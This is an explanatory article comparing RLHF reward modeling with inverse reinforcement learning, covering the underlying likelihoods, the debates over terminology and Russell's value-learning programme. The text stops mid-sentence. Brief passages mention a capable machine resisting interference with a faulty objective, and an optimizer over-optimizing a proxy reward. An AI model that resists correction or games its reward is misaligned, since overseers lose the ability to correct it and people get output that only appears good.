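# Is RLHF reward modeling a form of inverse reinforcement learning, or did it replace it?

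## The two methods and the three meanings of "inverse reinforcement learning"

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or act. The evidence is classically a set of demonstrations, which are records of someone performing a task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems. People compare samples of a system's output, a second network learns from those comparisons to score output, and further training pushes the system towards output that scores well. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and developers of most leading chatbots since have used some version of it.

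RLHF and IRL both start from evidence about people and end with a reward function that nobody wrote by hand. Some researchers conclude that RLHF is IRL applied to a convenient kind of data. IRL was also once the basis of a leading programme for aligning AI, or getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and other researchers think RLHF kept the reward function without the reasons for trusting it.

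### Reward, policy and trajectory

Both methods take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces these terms with the example of a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F.

The *state* is the room's current temperature. The thermostat's *action* is to set the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which gives the next state. The *reward function* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise", or gives a probability for each action. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions in one run, which might begin with 65 degrees, heater on, 66 degrees, heater on.

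A Markov decision process (MDP) is the whole set-up apart from the policy. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. Ordinary RL takes the reward as given and searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

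$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

So RL goes from reward to behavior, and IRL goes the other way.

### The problem Ng and Russell posed in 2000

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the standard IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): given optimal behavior in an MDP, extract the reward function that the behavior optimizes. They thought IRL could help a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it, or help a scientist find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

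The difficulty is that the problem has far too many answers. To see why, shrink the thermostat's world to two states, cold and warm. With the heater on, the room is warm at the next step; with the heater off, it is cold. An observer notices that the thermostat always leaves the heater on. Write $x$ for the reward of a cold step and $y$ for the reward of a warm one. Under the observed policy, starting from a warm room is worth $y + \gamma y + \gamma^2 y + \dots = y/(1-\gamma)$, and starting from a cold room is worth $x + \gamma y/(1-\gamma)$. Leaving the heater on is optimal exactly when the warm start is worth at least as much as the cold one, and that condition reduces to

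$$y \ge x.$$

The behavior reveals nothing else. It fits a reward of 0 for cold and 1 for warm, but it also fits 0 and 1000, or −6 and −5. It even fits 0 and 0, because an all-zero reward makes every policy equally good and so fits any behavior.

The same thing happens in every MDP. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture on the 2000 paper, derives the general condition. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that $a_1$ is the one the observed policy takes. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $V^\pi$ the list of values of each state under the policy. The policy is optimal if and only if $P_{a_1}V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ in every state and for every other action $a$. Since $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, this is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown reward:

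$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Setting $R = 0$ satisfies all of them. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with a rule of thumb. Among the rewards that fit, they chose the one that makes the observed policy outperform worse policies by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. In the two-state room, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the rule picks −1 for cold and 1 for warm. That answer is sensible, but it comes from the rule, since the thermostat would have behaved identically if the difference in reward between warm and cold were a hundredth as large.

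Their first algorithm handles a fully known policy over a finite set of states. The second handles a very large or infinite state space, where the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features. The third handles the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite number of trajectories. All three assume the demonstrator acts optimally. Later work often relaxed this assumption with a model of noisy choice, typically Boltzmann rationality, in which people pick better options more often but don't always pick the best one.

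### RLHF in three steps

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The best-known form of RLHF for language models comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used the work of 40 contractors to turn GPT-3, a model that merely continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

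The first step is supervised training. The contractors wrote the kind of answers they wanted to see, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. These answers are demonstrations in the ordinary sense, because a person did the task.

In the second step, the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Contractors ranked several of the language model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the network so that its scores predicted these preferences. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores.

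Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model answers a further batch of prompts, about 31,000 in this case, and no human labels these answers. The reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

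Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the current model $\pi$ produces, $r_\theta$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Lambert explains that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and that the optimizer will over-optimize this proxy without the penalty.

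Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of the parameters to those from the full-size GPT-3. Developers have since added many other stages, and RLHF is now one component of what they call post-training.

The terms from the thermostat example also apply to text, with some adjustment. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition appends the token, so "The color of the sky" becomes "The color of the sky is". Everything in this MDP is known exactly except the reward, which has to come from data. Lambert describes the usual implementation more coarsely, with the prompt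 as the state and the entire answer as a single action that ends the episode.

### Russell's three principles

While RLHF was being developed, Russell was arguing that AI as a field had the wrong goal. In what he calls the standard model, a machine optimizes a fixed objective that people give it. He objects that people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable enough machine will pursue a faulty one anyway and resist attempts to interfere. His example of a milder failure is a social media recommendation algorithm that maximizes clicks, since one way to get more clicks is to make users more predictable.

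In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model, and he restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its evidence about them should ultimately come from human behavior.

The last principle identifies a source of evidence but not how a machine should interpret it, and IRL was the method for interpreting it. IRL takes behavior as input and returns a reward function, or better, a range of reward functions that the behavior supports. The ambiguity that was a nuisance in 2000 is useful here, because if many reward functions fit what a person has done so far, a machine that has learned correctly from that person ought to be unsure which one is right.

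Russell concedes that uncertainty about the reward makes no difference if the machine can never learn more about it. A heating system that is uncertain whether the occupant of a house prefers 66 degrees or 74, and will never learn more, can maximize the average of the two candidate rewards, as in the standard model. But if the occupant might turn the dial, the system does better by avoiding drastic steps, watching the occupant and accepting correction. Russell therefore says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. He and his colleagues formalized this idea as the assistance game, originally called cooperative IRL, in which a machine helps a person whose reward function only the person knows.

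This research programme, the value-learning programme, is what critics of RLHF usually have in mind when they say that something went missing.

### Three meanings, two claims

The phrase "inverse reinforcement learning" has been used with three meanings. Arora and Doshi (2018) identified two of them in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that researchers see IRL both as a problem and as a class of methods.

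As a problem, IRL means recovering a reward function from choices. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguished two reasons for doing this. The reward can be just a step towards copying an expert's skill, or knowing it can be the goal in itself. Their example of the second was preference elicitation, and one common way to do this is to ask people which of two things they prefer.

As a class of methods, IRL means learning from demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A good driver trades off many things at once and would struggle to write down the exact weights, but can drive while a machine watches. Christiano and colleagues also used the term for learning from demonstrations, and they offered comparisons as an alternative for behavior that people can recognize but cannot perform, such as moving a robot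 with many joints and a body unlike a human one. With about an hour of comparisons, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) still distinguishes the two methods by the human input they use to learn desired behavior, which is expert demonstrations for IRL and preference feedback for RLHF.

The third meaning is the value-learning programme, or at least its foundation. In this sense, a system "uses IRL" if it treats human behaviour as evidence of what people want, has some account of how wants lead to behaviour, and stays open to correction about what those wants are.

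Two claims about RLHF seem to contradict each other. The absorption claim is that fitting a reward model to human comparisons is itself inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it infers a reward function from people's choices under a standard model of noisy choice. The abandonment claim is that when RLHF turned to raters' comparisons, it dropped the features that had made IRL an answer to the alignment problem: an explicit model of human behavior, uncertainty about the reward, and evidence from how people actually behave.

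Sun and van der Schaar write that RLHF "can be viewed" as an IRL method because it infers preferences or underlying objectives from human feedback. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, come closest to saying that RLHF abandoned IRL in *AssistanceZero* (2025), though they do not use that word. They object that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and they point out that assistance games need a model of how a human will respond, while RLHF does not.

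If IRL means the inference problem, the case for absorption is simple. RLHF infers an unknown reward from human choices, using an assumption about how those choices noisily reflect the reward. Christiano and colleagues reserved the name IRL for learning from demonstrations, but they described their learned reward as a latent factor that explains the human's judgments. A critic who claims that RLHF abandoned IRL in this sense would have to show that no such inference takes place.

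If IRL means learning a reward from demonstrations, then RLHF reward modeling is not IRL, almost by definition, because the reward model learns from comparisons. RLHF does use demonstrations in its first step, but only for imitation, not to learn a reward. Sun and van der Schaar use the term "IRL" in more than one sense. They list RLHF under preference-based RL in a table of problem settings, on a separate line from IRL, but some pages later they call it an IRL method. The two classifications are compatible because the table sorts methods by their data, while the later remark is based on what the method infers.

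Even in this sense, "replaced" slightly overstates what happened. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) returned to demonstrations and tested whether they alone could yield an explicit reward for training a language model. They trained a small classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, using a few features of each answer, and used its output as the reward. This improved models both with and without prior supervised training. Saying that RLHF replaced IRL in this sense describes which data most developers collect, but doesn't by itself settle questions about safety.

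On the programme meaning, the answer depends on what a developer assumes about the people who supply the evidence, whether the trained system keeps any doubt about their preferences, and whose preferences the evidence reflects, rather than on the formula or the type of data. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to align it to any broader notion of human values. A reader could accept every step of the absorption argument about inference and still hold that the programme's substance is gone, because the two claims are about different things.

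Sorting out the meanings does not settle the whole dispute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) flatly denies that RLHF is "an inverse problem in the IRL sense". It argues that IRL tries to rationalize observed behavior, whereas RLHF runs forward in two stages, first learning a reward from judgments and then solving the resulting decision problem. This disagreement with Sun and van der Schaar is about inference itself, so defining the data differently will not resolve it. Lambert's position is between the two. He says that IRL and reward modeling share the same high-level problem but differ so much in implementation and focus that people often treat them as separate fields. Whether the high-level problem really is the same depends on whether picking the better of two answers is the same kind of evidence as performing a task oneself.

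## Comparisons and demonstrations as choices from different sets of options

A demonstration, like a comparison, is a choice. Someone who takes the motorway to the airport chooses it over every other route, much as a rater who prefers the first of two answers chooses it over the second. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) built a formalism on this observation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and it is the best argument for the absorption claim. They treat comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of evidence, differing only in the options the person was choosing from.

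### Options, groundings and noisy choice

The formalism starts from an unknown reward function that gives each trajectory $\xi$ a number $r(\xi)$. To treat a person's behavior as evidence about $r$, a researcher has to specify what else the person could have done, how each option maps to a trajectory, and how reliably people choose options with higher reward.

The options make up the *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$. In a comparison the choice set is explicit, because the rater sees both trajectories. Nobody lists the alternatives to a demonstration, so its choice set is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues assume that the person chose from all the trajectories they could have demonstrated, a set written $\Xi$.

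A *grounding function* $\psi$ maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. This step is necessary because only trajectories have rewards, and the options people choose are often something else. If someone tells a robot to avoid the rug, the option they chose is a sentence, and $\psi$ maps it to a uniform distribution over the trajectories that stay off the rug. In comparisons and demonstrations, the options are already trajectories, so $\psi(\xi) = \xi$.

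The last ingredient is a rule for how people choose. Jeon and colleagues use Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

If an option grounds to a distribution over trajectories, its expected reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always picking the best one.

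Why exponentials? Jeon and colleagues derive them from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose that a person's choices earn on average $\epsilon$ less than the best option would. Many probability distributions over the options fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of them, so that the model assumes nothing about the person beyond the size of the shortfall. Write $p_c$ for the probability of option $c$ and $r_c$ for its reward. The task is to maximize $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ while keeping $\sum_c p_c = 1$ and $\sum_c p_c r_c = r_{\max} - \epsilon$. With multipliers $\mu$ and $\beta$ for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

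$$-\log p_c - 1 + \mu + \beta r_c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_c \propto \exp(\beta r_c).$$

The shortfall determines $\beta$. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the larger $\beta$ has to be.

Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the econometric literature on series of choices people make over time. These economists usually assume that each person chooses perfectly, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the observed choices follow exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. So a good fit to the formula does not show whether people make mistakes or the observer is missing some of their reasons.

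### Deriving the two likelihoods

A likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the data, considered as a function of what the researcher wants to learn, in this case the reward. To get the likelihood of a demonstration $\xi_D$, put every trajectory in the choice set:

$$P(\xi_D \mid r, \Xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}$$

Maximum-entropy IRL uses this model. It is a standard form of IRL that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced. The denominator in the model is called the partition function.

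For a comparison, put only the two trajectories on the screen in the choice set, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1))$:

$$P(\xi_1 \mid r, \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_2))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]\big)}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function $\sigma$ applied to a difference in scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. In RLHF for language models the trajectories are answers to a prompt $x$. Developers usually set $\beta$ to 1, since doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward. Taking the negative logarithm and adding up over all the comparisons, with $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the other, gives the loss that trains a reward model:

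$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

A small example shows how closely comparisons and demonstrations are related. Suppose there are only three possible trajectories, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Option | Reward | Exponential of reward | Probability when choosing from all three | Probability when choosing from A and B |
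|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | not available |

A demonstrator shows A with probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665. A rater who sees A and B prefers A with probability 7.389/10.107, or 0.731. Removing C from the demonstrator's distribution and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives the same result, 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731. This works for any pair from any choice set, because the partition function cancels. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the probability that a demonstrator shows A, given that they show either A or B.

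Learning also works the same way in both cases. Suppose a program can adjust the three scores freely to make the data more probable. The best direction to move each score is 1 if the person chose that option and 0 if they did not, minus the probability the model gave it. With a step size of 1 and the scores in the table as the starting point, a demonstration of A raises A's score by 0.335 and lowers B's by 0.245 and C's by 0.090. A rater's preference for A over B raises A's score by 0.269, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged.

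The noisy-choice model also removes much of the degeneracy that troubled Ng and Russell. In their setting, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, but here it predicts that the person picks all three options equally often, which can be tested against the data. Since $\log(P_A/P_B) = \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$, we can estimate how much better A is than B, in units of $1/\beta$, from how often the person makes mistakes. The zero point remains unknown, because adding 10 to every score changes no probability in either column. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, noting that comparisons identify only differences in reward. The same holds for demonstrations that begin from the same state.

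### How maximum-entropy IRL began

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers, and they started from an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method of learning from demonstrations. That method looks for behavior whose average features, such as miles of highway or number of left turns, match the expert's. When the expert is imperfect, many mixtures of behavior match those averages, and the method gives no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which makes some paths more likely than others only as far as the averages require. If a path's reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top f$ of its features, this distribution is given by the Boltzmann formula, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights.

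"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its model on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. Trained on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier IRL method.

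In their experiment, Ziebart and colleagues maximized the probability of each driver's path within a smaller class of "reasonably good paths" rather than the full choice set. This sped up the computation and excluded most routes that go in circles. A critic who says that RLHF isn't IRL because its choice set is too small would need to explain why shrinking the set was acceptable here.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models a driver as choosing among whole paths. Earlier Bayesian IRL applied the Boltzmann rule to each action separately, scoring an action by the best total reward obtainable after taking it. Suppose three equally good paths lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch of road. If the driver chooses among whole paths, each has probability one third. If the driver chooses turn by turn, the separate path gets a half and the other two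 get a quarter each, only because of where the road forks. On the paper's taxi data, the whole-path model did slightly better, matching at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the turn-by-turn model. So even within IRL, the set of options is an assumption about the person that affects the model's predictions.

The derivation also assumes that the person chooses a trajectory, which makes sense only if their actions determine what happens. When chance also affects the outcome, the person chooses only the actions, and Ziebart and colleagues could handle that case only approximately. Text meets the condition because adding a word to a sentence always has the same result. The parallel between the two likelihoods is therefore closer for language models than for many of the robots that IRL researchers had in mind.

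### The shared estimator of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) used the formula shared by RLHF and IRL to prove theorems about both. The paper is mostly about RLHF, but its sixth section applies the same analysis to IRL and gives what they describe as the first sample complexity bound (a guarantee about how much data a method needs) for maximum-entropy IRL.

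The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. In the three-option example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, because the person first picks A from three and then B from the remaining two. With two options, the model is Bradley-Terry. If the options are all possible trajectories and only the first pick is recorded, it is maximum-entropy IRL.

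Zhu and colleagues then apply the same estimator everywhere. It is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with true weights $\theta^\star$. (Real reward models usually learn their features as well.) For a comparison of two answers they prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimated weights satisfy

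$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is a constant, $B$ is a limit on the size of the weights, $\lambda$ is a small positive number that the analyst picks, and $\gamma$ is a number that shrinks as the possible rewards get more extreme. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which differences between options appear in the data, so the left-hand side measures error only in directions the data are informative about. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in most statistical problems.

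The bounds for the other kinds of data have the same form. They differ mainly in a factor that depends on the size of the choice set and multiplies the first term under the square root.

| Evidence | Choice set | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of two answers | The two answers | 1 |
| A ranking of $K$ answers | The $K$ answers | $K^4$ |
| One observed action (action-based IRL) | All actions $\mathcal{A}$ | $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert^2$ |
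| One demonstrated trajectory (maximum-entropy IRL) | All trajectories $\mathcal{T}(s)$ from the starting state $s$ | $\sup_s \lvert\mathcal{T}(s)\rvert^2$ |

The last factor can be very large. A task with ten steps and two possible actions at each has 1,024 trajectories, and squaring that gives about a million. Taken at face value, the bound implies that you need about a million times as many demonstrations as comparisons.

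These bounds are upper limits on the error, so they don't establish that demonstrations are a poor source of information. Zhu and colleagues expect that a better analysis could improve the dependence on the number of trajectories. The matrix $\Sigma$ also differs from row to row, so the rows measure error in slightly different units. In an experiment by Jeon and colleagues, however, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at the start, when the algorithm had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The experiment simulated a person who never makes mistakes in small grid worlds where the reward depended on three color features, and the algorithm could ask at each step for either a demonstration or a comparison. The early advantage makes sense because a flawless demonstration of A establishes that A is at least as good as both B and C, whereas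 one comparison settles only one of these, although simulating a person who never errs does favor demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues suggest turning each demonstration into comparisons by pairing the demonstrated trajectory with each alternative and counting it as the winner every time. OpenAI similarly split each ranking of $K$ answers for InstructGPT into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The split changes the likelihood slightly. In the example, A beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881, and the product is 0.644, whereas the probability of choosing A from all three is 0.665. For rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove that the split estimator still converges on the right answer but is less efficient in large samples than the estimator based on the true likelihood. Their simulations also showed this gap, which was larger for rankings of nine options than of four.

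They also note a limit to the parallel. In IRL, they write, "no comparison is queried", so the researcher sees only what the person did. In RLHF, somebody decides which two answers to show and can pick pairs that fill gaps in the existing data. The researcher therefore knows which options the person had in a comparison, but has to assume what they were in a demonstration.

Jeon and colleagues warn that this assumption may be false. Suppose that a driver has never heard of route A and takes B, the better of the two routes she knows. The correct choice set is B and C, in which B has probability 0.731. A researcher who includes A gives the same behavior a probability of only 0.245, and will adjust the rewards to make B look better than it is relative to A. The driver made no mistake at all, but the method learns something false about what she wants. A comparison avoids this particular error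 because both options are in front of the rater. (Whether the rater has read them carefully is another matter.)

### Why a pair is cheap and a full set is not

The difference in the size of the choice set is also the main reason RLHF was so much easier to apply to language models. Scoring one demonstration requires evaluating the partition function, a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens.

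Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming, a technique that reuses shared parts of a calculation, to avoid listing every path. Many routes across Pittsburgh pass through the same intersection, and what can happen afterwards doesn't depend on how the driver got there, so the algorithm can work backwards from the destination and calculate the sum once for each intersection. This doesn't work for text if the state is everything written so far, as Sun and van der Schaar define it. Two different beginnings then never lead to the same state, so there are no shared parts to reuse.

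The program must also redo the work each time it changes the reward. The update from a demonstration compares the features of what the expert did with the average features of expert behavior predicted by the model. Finding that average means working out how a near-optimal agent would behave under the current guess at the reward, which is itself an RL problem. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes classic IRL as a nested loop with a full RL procedure inside it. Some newer methods run only one or a few steps of policy improvement per update, and the paper proposes a method without the loop. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) had already identified the partition function as the main computational challenge in large or continuous domains.

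For a pair of answers, the sum has two terms. The reward model scores both, and the loss is a logistic loss on the difference between the scores. RLHF still needs RL to train the language model, but calculating the reward model's loss does not require solving an RL problem.

IRL can work at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, road networks have the shared structure that text lacks.

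Another solution is to use a smaller choice set. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) argue that Jeon and colleagues' treatment of demonstrations is hard to use when there are very many possible behaviors and the reward is a neural network. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as a choice between the demonstrated trajectory and the trajectories that the learning system has produced so far. It models comparisons with the usual pairwise formula and learns from both kinds of evidence with a single loss function. When both were available but scarce, LEOPARD did better than the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons second. With demonstrations alone, it usually did better than an established IRL method and never did worse.

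Brown and colleagues simulated their feedback and drew the comparisons from the logistic formula itself, so their results are weak evidence about how real people choose. They do show a continuum between the two methods. A choice set can hold two trajectories, a few hundred from the system's own attempts, a class of reasonably good routes, or every possible trajectory. Anyone who uses the likelihood to separate RLHF from IRL has to say where on this scale the line falls.

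### A looser argument, and what people call the methods

Sun and van der Schaar give a shorter argument for the absorption claim, based only on the fact that RLHF infers what people want from their feedback. They apply the same reasoning to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

RLHF reward modeling does infer preferences from feedback, but that alone doesn't make it inverse reinforcement learning. A hotel that averages its guests' star ratings also infers preferences from feedback, and that isn't considered inverse reinforcement learning. The argument from choice sets also requires a set of options, a link from options to trajectories, and a rule for how people choose, and it yields a formula that others can check.

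Their table of problem settings supports their case better than the remark about feedback does, even though it lists the two methods on separate lines. The entries for inverse RL and preference-based RL differ only in the data. In both, the learner has a model of the environment, receives no external reward and learns a reward model. The table is therefore consistent with the argument from choice sets about what the methods share.

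Their definition of IRL is harder to reconcile with the claim. They write that in IRL, a learner finds a reward such that maximizing it reproduces the behavior in the data. RLHF developers instead hope that the trained model will improve on the answers in the data, both those that raters rejected and those they merely found less bad. Under this definition, RLHF counts as IRL only if "the behavior in the data" means the raters' act of choosing, not the answers they chose between. Jeon and colleagues do treat the choosing as the behavior in their formalism.

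Researchers still differ on whether to call learning a reward from comparisons a form of IRL. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats some preference-based methods as an alternative to classical IRL because they learn a reward from pairwise comparisons instead of plain trajectories. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry Pairwise Contrastive IRL" for a method that sorts patients' recorded trajectories into good and bad ones and trains a reward function to score every good one above every bad one. This method uses the same loss as RLHF, but its pairs come from the sorting rather than from a rater's judgments.

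Jeon and colleagues reserve the name IRL for learning from demonstrations, though some who take up their argument are less careful. They list comparisons as a separate type of feedback and describe both demonstrations and comparisons as reward-rational choices. Their formalism also covers spoken instructions, praise and punishment, and switching a robot off. If fitting the formalism were enough to make something IRL, all of these would be IRL, and the claim that RLHF is IRL would be less interesting than it sounds.

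### What a shared likelihood proves

Within the Boltzmann model, learning a reward from comparisons and learning one from demonstrations are the same statistical problem with different choice sets. A proof that depends only on the form of the likelihood carries over from one to the other, as the bounds of Zhu and colleagues do. The zero point of the reward is ambiguous in both cases. A researcher can also combine the two kinds of data by multiplying their likelihoods, if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. Because this equivalence follows algebraically from the model, denying any connection between RLHF and IRL as inference problems requires rejecting the Boltzmann model for either comparisons or demonstrations.

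The same likelihood formula can describe very different things. Chess ratings rest on essentially the Bradley-Terry model, with players in place of answers and games in place of judgments, but a player's rating doesn't measure how much anyone wants that player to win. Interpreting a score as a reward requires the extra assumption that a person chose one option over another because they wanted it more. Whether that assumption holds for paid raters, and whether Bradley-Terry describes them at all, depend on how and why the raters choose, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

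Although demonstrations and comparisons share a formula, the rationality parameter $\beta$ can differ between them, and Jeon and colleagues allow each its own. For example, someone may be a clumsy driver but an excellent judge of driving, in which case $\beta$ is low for their demonstrations and high for their comparisons. Using a single $\beta$ for both would then give the demonstrations too much weight or the comparisons too little.

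Demonstrators and raters also differ in what they have to do before choosing. A demonstrator has to produce a trajectory, which means working out what each action will lead to, while a rater only has to look at two that already exist. The two likelihoods look alike partly because both start from finished trajectories. Even so, one can accept the formula without calling RLHF a form of IRL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as a binary logit, the economist's name for a noisy choice between two options, and takes the options to be segments of trajectories. This is Jeon and colleagues' analysis in different terms, yet the survey denies that RLHF is an inverse problem in the IRL sense.

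## Whether anything is being inverted: planning, short clips and direct preference optimization

Someone can accept that comparisons and demonstrations share a formula and still object to the word "inverse", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does. A sharper version of the objection is that people have to plan in order to act on what they want, and IRL works backwards through that planning. On this view, a reward model doesn't invert anything, because it is fitted by ordinary regression to pairs of finished answers, each pair labeled with the winner.

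### What IRL has to undo

Planning turns a reward function into a course of action, and IRL has to repeat the planning for every candidate reward. Suppose a driver turns left out of her street. The turn itself gives her almost no reward, whether she wants a fast journey or a view of the sea. It becomes evidence of which she wants only once somebody has used a map to work out where she would go next in each case. Sun and van der Schaar note that IRL methods commonly assume access to the environment's dynamics, so the learner can try out as many courses of action as it needs.

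Fitting a reward model to complete answers involves none of this, because nothing comes after either answer that would have to be planned for. The same kind of regression could predict which of two wines a judge will prefer from their sugar and acidity, and nobody would call that inverting a planner.

The usual reply is that a one-step problem is a limiting case of IRL. In RL, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards has two parts:

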